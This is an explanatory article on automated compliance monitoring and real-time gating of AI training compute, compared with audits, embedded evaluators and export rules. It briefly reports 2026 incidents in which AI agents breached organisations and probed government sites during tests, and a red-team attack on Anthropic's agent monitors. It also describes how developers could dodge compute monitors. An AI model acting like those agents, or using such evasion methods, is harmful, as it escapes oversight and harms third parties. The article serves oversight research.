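# Automated compliance monitoring and real-time resource gating of AI workloads

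## What monitoring and gating of AI computing work mean

Automated compliance monitoring continuously checks whether the jobs running on AI hardware obey a rule. Real-time resource gating uses the result to determine whether a job keeps its computing resources or loses some or all of them while it is still running. The monitor measures jobs and compares them with the rule, and the gate controls the resources. Data centres already operate parts of both for billing and managing capacity, but other parts, especially those meant to sit inside the chip, exist mostly as designs.

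An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. A cluster is a group of thousands of accelerators joined by fast network links so that they act as one system. Any job on a cluster is a workload, and AI workloads are mainly training or inference. Training produces a model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at each step. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

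A large training run is a single job lasting weeks or months, while inference consists of vast numbers of small jobs. Together, these small jobs take up most AI computing, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). They can also be counted. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern inference, reports that all four vendors it covers already attach a token count to each request (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Legislators have so far aimed their numerical limits at training.

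A developer builds models, and a compute provider owns or operates accelerators and lets others use them. One company often does both. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a company that supplies computing power to its own model-builders as a compute provider, so that a developer cannot avoid a rule by using its own accelerators.

### Why computing power is the usual target

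A regulator could in principle monitor the data, algorithms, skilled people or computing power that go into a model. Sastry and colleagues favour computing power because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which requires a large building and a grid connection. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, most crudely by unplugging the network cable. A published algorithm or dataset, by contrast, can be copied around the world at almost no cost. Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and read their speed from a specification sheet. The concentrated supply chain also helps, since TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

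These properties weaken as the installation shrinks or its owner tries to hide it. Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods for international agreements, finds that monitoring known chips one by one stays workable as the legal limit falls, but detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable. Computing power is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a rougher one for the harm it might cause.

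### The EU threshold and a running example

The best-known limit is in the EU's AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding this threshold is legal, but the Act then classifies the model as one with systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025.

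The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives a formula for the hardware-based count:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips reach.

If a cluster of 10,000 H100s runs at 40% of an assumed peak of about 989 trillion operations a second per chip, it performs 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or roughly 3.96 × 10^18, operations a second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 2.5 million seconds, which is 29 days, or about 7 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation the same cluster needs 23 days, while 100,000 chips at 40% need slightly less than three days.

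For many large language models, the Commission accepts a second method of estimating the same number, the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, this gives about 10^25 FLOP. Neither method requires anyone outside the company to inspect its chips.

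The developer makes the estimate by whatever method it prefers, and the Commission asks only that the figure be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. For the example cluster, a report of exactly 10^25 FLOP could mean anywhere from about 20 to 38 days of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all depended on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered having the regulator compare the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate. This would expose careless reports but not fraudulent ones, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates, and even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

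Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, demand corrective measures up to recall from the market, and impose fines. These powers apply to the company or the finished model, and do not let the Commission cut off a run in progress from its computing cluster.

### The loop

A rule stricter than the EU's could forbid any training run from exceeding 10^25 FLOP without a permit. A monitor and a gate would apply this rule to the example cluster by repeating the same series of steps.

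1. Rule. An authority states the limit in a form a machine can test, including which work counts towards it.
2. Measurement. The monitor collects chip numbers, hours and utilisation. The cluster adds about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day.
3. Comparison. The monitor sets the running total against the limit. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which compute providers track accumulated chip-hours and raise warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without reading customers' data or code. A warning at 80% would come on day 24.
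4. Decision. Software, a person, or one after the other settles what the reading warrants. The designers must also choose what happens when no decision is possible: a system that fails open lets the work continue, and one that fails closed stops it.
5. Action. The gate leaves the job alone, refuses it more chips, slows it, or suspends it.
6. Record. The system stores the readings, the version of the rule and the decision, so that somebody else can check them later.
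7. Appeal. The developer contests the decision before someone with the power to reverse it, and a successful challenge may send the authority back to amend the rule.

Most published work covers only part of this sequence. Heim and colleagues give compute providers the roles of securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying and enforcing. Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

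Monitoring and gating are of little use if the measurements behind them are false, so the measurements need to be verified. The usual model has a prover that claims to comply and a verifier that checks the claim. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring training, assumes that the prover will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore has to check that the declared workloads are what the prover claims and establish that there are no others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats these as separate tasks. It does not address which workloads a law should allow or the problem of undeclared computers. Even an excellent monitor on one cluster can miss an undeclared cluster in another country.

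### Neighbouring kinds of control

An export ban restricts the sale of a chip but doesn't let the exporting government see what runs on it once it is abroad. US rules have recently begun to cover how chips are used as well as where they are shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In mid-November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for covered chips when a party knows they are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other places, access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance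 (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export law. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes. The National Law Review's account indicates that the law still relies on licences, customer checks and records.

Filters on a model's answers check content. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes a gateway between a company's AI systems and its other resources, which would strip sensitive information from prompts, block unauthorised actions by AI agents and screen outputs, deciding each case in under a tenth of a second. Such a gateway might stop a model from giving out a dangerous recipe, but it would not detect a new model being trained nearby, which has no users yet and produces no answers to filter. A compute monitor may detect a heavy inference load but would not show what the users asked.

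An ordinary IT compliance dashboard shows a firm's own staff whether, for example, its disks are encrypted and its software is up to date. It could also display a compute monitor's readings, but it has no gate, and there is usually no outside party with reason to doubt the readings.

### The case for real-time gating

The argument for stopping a workload while it runs, instead of inspecting it afterwards, holds only if four premises are all true. The following sections test each one.

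1. A serious breach can begin and end between audits. The example cluster crosses the EU threshold in 29 days, well inside a yearly audit cycle, and Erben and colleagues regard notice at the end of training as too late for preventive governance. But big runs take preparation. The same study puts infrastructure planning at three to twelve months before training, and the final commitment of chips at anything from days to two weeks before. A duty to give notice at that point would catch every developer willing to obey it, with no gate at all. The premise carries weight mainly for developers who conceal a run or understate it.

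2. The breach shows in something a machine can check. Heim and colleagues argue that data compute providers largely hold already can reveal the type of a workload and the amount of computation it has consumed. Physical signals may serve too. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU (the type of chip to which the H100 belongs) and trained a detector on permitted work only. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a strong laboratory result, though even one false alarm per chip every nine hours would be a great many across 10,000 chips. And the signal separates training from inference, which is less than many rules would need. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit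 and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

3. Someone can withhold the resources in time, at a tolerable cost. Timing looks like the easier half, at least for a rule about total computation. In the example an hour's delay lets through about 0.14% of the threshold, so a person could review the case before the gate closes. Cost is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubt, but a mistaken shutdown of the example cluster wastes 240,000 chip-hours a day, and on a cluster that serves inference it also cuts off the customers.

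4. Whoever holds the gate can be constrained. A power to stop unlawful training is also a power to stop a competitor or a political opponent. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of governing through compute. They would exempt small-scale computing, revisit the controls periodically and attach procedural safeguards to every one of them. The structure of the industry makes this harder, since the most advanced AI research, as Heim and colleagues observe, takes place at or with the largest cloud companies. The firm with its hand on the gate may be the developer's landlord, its business partner, or the developer itself.

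## How continuous monitoring differs from periodic human audits

In a periodic audit, people examine an organisation's records, systems and practices against a standard at intervals. Audits of company accounts are the familiar example. The auditors agree a date and scope with the organisation, request documents, test a sample of them, interview some staff and sign a report weeks or months later. In a surprise inspection, the inspectors arrive without an agreed date and look at whatever is happening that day.

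Continuous auditing automates most of the evidence collection, but an auditor still draws the conclusions. Software gathers logs and settings, runs the auditor's tests on them every day or every hour, and passes on the exceptions for review. The idea comes from finance, and *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI version as automatic, periodic checks of an AI system's controls and risks. Continuous monitoring has no auditor, and the operator's own software usually does the checking. Two companies could run identical software on identical logs, one for auditing and the other for monitoring, and the difference would be who chose what to check and who is responsible for the conclusion.

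Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices, for a few weeks or indefinitely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving them roughly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk work.

| | Timing | Coverage | Evidence | Independence | Judgement | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
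| Periodic audit | Yearly or quarterly, on known dates | A sample from the whole period | Documents, tests, interviews | Outside firm, though the company usually pays | Broad | None; the auditor reports |
| Surprise inspection | Unannounced days | Whatever is on site that day | Direct observation | Usually a public authority | Broad but hurried | Depends on the statute |
| Continuous auditing | Daily or hourly tests | Controls that leave logs | Machine records chosen by the auditor | As good as the auditor's | A person interprets the exceptions | None by itself |
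| Continuous monitoring | Seconds to minutes | All declared hardware | Meter readings and logs | Weak if the operator runs it | Only what the rule encodes | Immediate, if it drives a gate |
| Embedded evaluators | Weeks, or permanent | Internal systems within an agreed scope | All of the above, plus daily contact | Outsiders on the developer's premises and terms | Broad, with context | None so far; they escalate |

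Continuous monitoring suits automated gating because its readings can trigger a cutoff directly. But a law can also give a person the power to stop work. Charnock and colleagues cite meat production as one of the industries with on-site inspection, and in US slaughterhouses a federal inspector can halt the line. No AI law has yet created an inspector with that power.

### The chance of arriving during the run

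The example cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If an inspector spends one day there every quarter, and the run starts at a time unrelated to the visits, the chance that a visit falls inside the run is 29/91, or about 32%. With yearly visits, it is 29/365, or about 8%. For the three-day run on 100,000 chips, the chance drops to about 3% with quarterly visits and under 1% with yearly visits.

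Even these figures overstate how well inspections work, because detecting a run is easier than detecting a breach. An inspector who arrives on day 5 finds a job at 17% of the threshold, which is legal. She can learn that it will exceed the threshold only by asking how long it is meant to last or by reading the plan. The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't know the inspection date. If inspections always fall on the first Monday of the quarter, the developer has about 90 days between them, enough for three such runs in a row.

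Random dates solve the calendar problem at the price of many more visits. If inspectors draw n days at random from the year, the chance that at least one lands in the run is

1 − (1 − 29/365)^n

which gives 28% for four visits and 63% for twelve. Reaching 95% takes about 37, or one every ten days. Thirteen evenly spaced visits would be certain to hit the run, but only against a developer who made no attempt to dodge them. Somewhere along this curve it becomes cheaper to leave a person or a meter on the site.

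An auditor who is not present during a training run may still find evidence of it later in the cluster's job logs, the electricity bills and the finished model itself. If the logs and bills are complete and have not been falsified, a yearly audit will find the run after six months on average, and a quarterly one after six or seven weeks. That delay can be acceptable when a rule requires developers to evaluate and secure their large models, provided the penalty is large enough to deter violations. But it is too long if the aim is to prevent certain models from existing at all, because somebody may have copied the weights by then.

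Continuous recording and continuous reading are separate choices. A sealed meter that counted every FLOP on a cluster would expose every run there even if it were read only once a year, with no gate or live connection. Reading the meter while a job is running is necessary only for prevention. Regulators could therefore get much of what attracts them to continuous monitoring by requiring the meter without the gate.

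### Two experiments with air pollution

Nobody has compared these regimes on AI clusters, but environmental regulators have run both, and economists have measured the results.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied intermittent monitoring in the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, many stations that measure fine particles run for 24 hours once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Zou compared satellite readings of particles above the monitored areas on days when the ground station was on and days when it was off. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and ordinary weekday traffic could not explain the difference because the six-day cycle moves through the days of the week. The gap was widest during high-pollution periods, when an area had a real chance of failing the standard, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on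 monitored days.

An average gap of 1.6% is small, but a city's air quality depends mostly on weather and on thousands of drivers who don't know the monitoring schedule. A training run has one owner, who can reschedule all of it. If monitoring followed a published one-day-in-six schedule, the developer in the example could save the job's state, run something innocent on the monitored day and resume the next morning. The run would take 35 days instead of 29. The response to a known schedule could therefore be much larger than in Zou's data. AI is easier to monitor in another respect, because particles that a factory emits on an unmonitored day blow away, whereas every day of training adds to a cumulative total and may leave a trace in the records.

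*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) examines China's switch from human to automated reporting of air pollution. Local officials had been responsible for the pollution figures that the central government used to judge them. The government then automated the monitoring stations, city by city, so that readings went directly to the centre. The study ran 654 regression discontinuity designs, which compare readings just before and just after the date of automation, when the true air quality should barely differ. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, jumped by 35% and stayed up, while satellite data showed no matching jump in actual pollution. Under-reporting had been worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

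This case closely parallels self-reported training computation. A 35% jump means the old figures were about three-quarters of the new ones. A developer that understated a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the same proportion would report 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. That figure would also be within the 30% accuracy that the Commission asks for, although the margin covers only honest mistakes.

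But the Chinese result depended on conditions that AI regulators mostly lack. The central government controlled the new stations, the stations sampled open air, and researchers could check the readings against satellite data. A compute monitor sits in a building owned by the party with a reason to cheat, and regulators can't check its FLOP count by satellite. The study also measured whether reporting became more honest, not whether the air became cleaner. Better records don't necessarily reduce harm. When US regulators required electronic logs in trucks, crashes did not fall.

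### What the law asks of AI auditors

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first US state law to require third-party audits of AI models. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

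The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, while the example run alone costs about $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

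The audit covers whether the developer follows its published safety framework. The statute uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, but it does not require the auditor to verify any developer's count. The timing of audits is also a weakness, because a developer can plan, train and finish a covered model between one audit and the next. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The Act's reporting duties are faster. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

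A California law enacted on 9 September 2026 regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to commission audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list material gaps in the evidence or access available to them, which is useful because developers decide what outsiders see. To protect auditors' independence, an earlier version of the bill barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

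Another California law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems and have to meet requirements for expertise and independence, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the national government license such organisations and require developers of large frontier models to hire them.

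The EU's AI Act comes closer to continuous monitoring, but of deployed systems rather than training. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, must build them to log events automatically throughout their working life and must keep those logs for at least six months. They must also run post-market monitoring, a planned collection and analysis of data on how the system performs in use. These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The logs will record what a deployed system did, but not how much computation went into training it, and they will not cover a model that never leaves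 the laboratory.

### How much an audit can promise

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and extend their assessment to the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out deception large enough to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

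On the AAL scale, only AAL-4 rules out deception such as a concealed training run, and no audit available today reaches that level. Real-time gating is strongest against concealed runs, but a monitor alone cannot rule them out either if they use undeclared hardware.

Brundage and colleagues also argue for checking more often even if nobody is cheating, because AI systems change so quickly that a correct audit finding can mislead within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. A finding about the example cluster might hold for 10,000 chips and a particular version of the scheduling software, and expire when the operator installs more chips. Automated monitoring is suited to detecting such changes. The mature system they describe combines periodic human examination of governance and safety culture, reviews of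 major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automated monitoring of fast-changing technical settings.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators aim to combine an auditor's judgement with a monitor's timing. Charnock and colleagues count two trials so far. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which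 were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies have since promised more. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-like access. These promises are voluntary, as is the White House accord of 29 September, which also provides for outside auditors. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would have editorial control, and the developer would have a narrow right to redact. They mention that embedded evaluators could one day check future commitments on the pace of development. A cap on training computation would be one such commitment.

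For such a cap, an on-site evaluator who sits in the planning meetings has an advantage over any meter, because they could hear of a large run months before it starts. The monitor's 80% warning comes on day 24.

A resident evaluator hears only what the developer lets her hear. The agreement between the two sides sets the scope of her work, which may exclude a team in another building. Over a long stay, she also makes friends and comes to share the staff's outlook, which helps her understand the company but may make her slower to accuse it. When she finds something serious, she can escalate it to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the board or another oversight body, or to a government body. She does not stop the workload herself at any of these stages.

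### Delays in the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show roughly how long serious events can go unrecognised inside well-resourced companies. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents, running in an internal test, had probably been responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The outside investigators' findings followed on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

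Other gaps were longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

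A 72-hour reporting rule shortens only the last part of such a delay, because the 72 hours start when the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred. If the Illinois duty had applied to the Hugging Face attack, and the attack had met the Act's demanding definition of a critical safety incident, a 72-hour period starting on 20 July would have ended on 23 July. That is ten days after the attack ended, and a yearly audit would have been even slower.

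A compute monitor might not have been quicker. The agents in the Hugging Face case were running in a test that OpenAI had started, on compute they were supposed to use, so their FLOP count would probably have looked normal throughout. These cases are stronger evidence for watching what agents do in real time than for metering chips.

### Automating the auditor's work

Continuous auditing would close part of the gap between periodic audits and continuous monitoring while keeping a human auditor. It depends on a supply of evidence, so Waltersdorfer and colleagues define the auditability of an AI system as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records for answering concrete questions about it. They drew on two industrial projects, a government agency's tool for extracting information from environmental permits and a platform on which small companies store health data for research.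 Workshops with the partners produced four requirements: someone must identify which records matter at each stage of the system's life, tools must handle records in many formats, collection must be automatic, and people with little technical training must be able to query the collected records.

The sample questions from these projects show which parts of an audit can be automated. Software can answer whether the platform checked patients' consent before collecting their data, or whether a given execution ran successfully. A broader question, such as what developers did to prevent bias while building a model, requires documents and someone to interpret them. AuditMAI is a blueprint, partly implemented in a prototype called AuditBox, and neither project involved a training cluster or tested whether continuous auditing catches more violations than yearly auditing. A compute rule would probably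 divide the work in a similar way, with software checking whether a cluster has passed 10^25 FLOP and people judging whether the developer took proper precautions first.

In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) argue against periodic manual audits. Before automation, they write, an audit for a common security certificate typically took more than 100 person-hours of collecting screenshots, settings and policy documents, and any change to the system before submission could make the evidence wrong. Their framework replaces this with short-lived, read-only probes that check whether a control exists and is correctly configured, without reading source code or users' prompts. It also looks for undeclared AI systems by searching data from a company's existing monitoring tools.

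This is a conceptual design, and several of its authors work for consultancies and technology companies, so its favorable claims need some discounting. The search for undeclared systems finds only those that send data to the monitoring tools it reads. It would catch an engineer's unregistered experiment but miss a cluster that someone hid on purpose by leaving it disconnected.

According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), continuous auditing finds problems as they arise and spares staff repeated requests for logs and walkthroughs, but it requires upfront spending on infrastructure, engineers to maintain it, and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. The paper suggests using continuous auditing only for technical controls, where assurance becomes outdated fastest, and reviewing the company's structures yearly.

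The idea of pairing audits with automatic intervention dates back to at least 2021. By then, Malta's technology regulator had an assurance scheme for AI systems. It was mostly voluntary but compulsory where another authority required it, as the health authority did for the national COVID-19 tracing app. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021), written partly by the regulator's leadership, discusses the scheme alongside runtime verification, in which extra code monitors a running system and takes corrective action when it leaves its permitted bounds. Ellul and colleagues wanted runtime verification because testing before release covers only the situations the testers thought of.

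### What auditors can do that monitors cannot

If a monitor shows that 10,000 chips ran at 40% of their peak for 29 days, an auditor can ask the engineer who launched the job why the company split it between two accounts, and whether colleagues are running anything similar elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff and see records of how a company allocates its computing power. Interviews may be the best way available to find hidden compute, since even a data centre that no monitor covers has people who built it and people who work there. Employees can lie or keep quiet, but DLA Piper notes that the Illinois law includes protection for whistleblowers.

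Auditors can also judge whether required work is good enough. Suppose a rule requires a risk assessment before a run passes 10^25 FLOP. Software can confirm that the file exists, is signed and predates the run, but a person who knows the subject has to notice that the assessment considers only harmless uses, or that its author reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Illinois requires this sort of judgment from its auditors, who must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

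The monitor itself also has to be audited. During METR's three-week audit at Anthropic, a person attacked an automated system and found weaknesses that its owner had missed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators of agent monitoring ask whether it covers the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews the flags properly. The same questions apply to a compute monitor. An auditor at the example cluster could walk the aisles and count accelerators against the monitor's list, start a test job that breaks the rule and time the alarm, and then read through past alarms to see who dismissed them and why. The auditor would also check who can change the threshold. Under California's new law, a registered auditor may not audit a system that it designed or operated for the client, so the company that supplies the monitor could not also certify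 it.

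## Turning a rule into something a machine can check

A monitor can compare a reading with a rule only after someone has rewritten the rule as a condition on recorded facts. Engineers call this policy as code. Cloud operators already use it for routine settings, for instance to refuse any new storage that lacks encryption. The running example forbids a training run above 10^25 FLOP without a permit, and a first attempt at coding that might look like this:

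```
if   total_flop(run) > 1e25
and  no valid permit covers run
then refuse further chips and notify a reviewer
```

The condition has a threshold, 10^25, and an exception path: legitimate cases get through with a permit that the software can look up in a register. If the register is offline, the gate has to either let the workload run (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

The word "total" leaves the time window unspecified. Suppose the programmer takes it to mean the total over any 30 days. The example cluster performs about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so it breaks the rule. On half the chips, the same run finishes on day 59 but performs only 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP in any 30 days, so it never breaks the rule. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by counting cumulative computation.

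"Run" is harder to define. A developer could train a model for 6 × 10^24 FLOP, save it, and continue a month later for another 5 × 10^24 under a new job name. Both jobs are legal if the code counts each as a separate run, but they form a single illegal run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it tracks the weights from one job to the next. Legislators can leave this question to the courts, but a programmer has to answer it before the software can start, and the answer changes which training is legal.

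### What the rule refers to

How hard a rule is to code depends mainly on the kind of fact it refers to. The table is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Kind of fact | Example | What software can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No run above 10^25 FLOP without a permit | Chip counts, hours, utilisation | Whether the readings are true and complete |
| Identity | No large rentals to companies with a parent in a listed country | Contracts, company registers | Who really controls the customer |
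| Location | No chips in a listed country without a licence | Shipping records, site addresses | Whether the chips have moved |
| Procedure | A risk assessment before training | That a signed file exists and predates the run | Whether the assessment is any good |
| Purpose | Computing for product recommendations only | Job labels, software names, patterns of use | What the work is for |
| Harm | No model that creates a catastrophic risk | Test scores | What the model will do once people use it |

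An instrument can measure a quantity. Software can look up identity and location, but usually in other people's records, so any errors in those records carry over into the check. For a procedure, software can at least check that a file exists. Purpose depends on what people intend, and most harm has not yet happened when the gate must allow or block a workload. This order of difficulty has exceptions. For example, a data centre's street address is easier to establish than the owner of a shell company.

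A single rule can combine conditions that software can check fully with conditions it can check only in part. A January 2026 US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of those to customers in the United States. It also requires the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A spreadsheet is enough to check the first condition. For the second, a programmer could test whether the recipient has a written procedure and a complete file on each customer, but a recipient could have both without its checks being rigorous.

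### The American rule on remote access

The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips is a useful test because it is already law and centres on a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public is still commenting on it. The bureau filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

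Even a simple time window needs a convention for holidays if everyone is to calculate the same deadline. Morrison Foerster says the 60-day comment period ends on 19 January 2027, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January. The dates presumably differ because day 60, 18 January, is a federal holiday.

The rule's limit is 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824, and

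12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's similar estimate of about 750 chips. At the power consumption given earlier for a 20,000-chip cluster, 758 H100s draw just under a megawatt. The example cluster is 13 times the limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. A company could have exported more than twice as much without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced framework from January 2025 that the new rule rescinds.

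TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to the computing capacity a customer can access, not the total computation the customer performs. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s and ran them at 40% utilisation would stay under the limit and still reach 10^25 FLOP in just under 13 months.

Software can do all of this arithmetic, but the rule's wording is harder to turn into code. Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Dublin. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they supply 12.7 million. The rule adds the two if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large cloud companies copy some data between their sites, so a programmer would have to decide how much copying makes two sites count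 as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they supply to restricted customers from the rest, which would make it clearer whether the sites are linked.

It is also unclear whose use to add up. WilmerHale's description suggests that the limit applies to the combined use of all companies within the rule's scope. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track each customer group's use against the limit. Ten unrelated Chinese firms with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit under the first reading, but each would be far below it under the second.

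A customer falls under the rule if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. If the registers are complete, software can trace a chain of shareholders up to a company that nobody else controls, though a 50-50 joint venture may have no single ultimate parent. The list of countries needs a date and a version number. Katten names 24 besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22.

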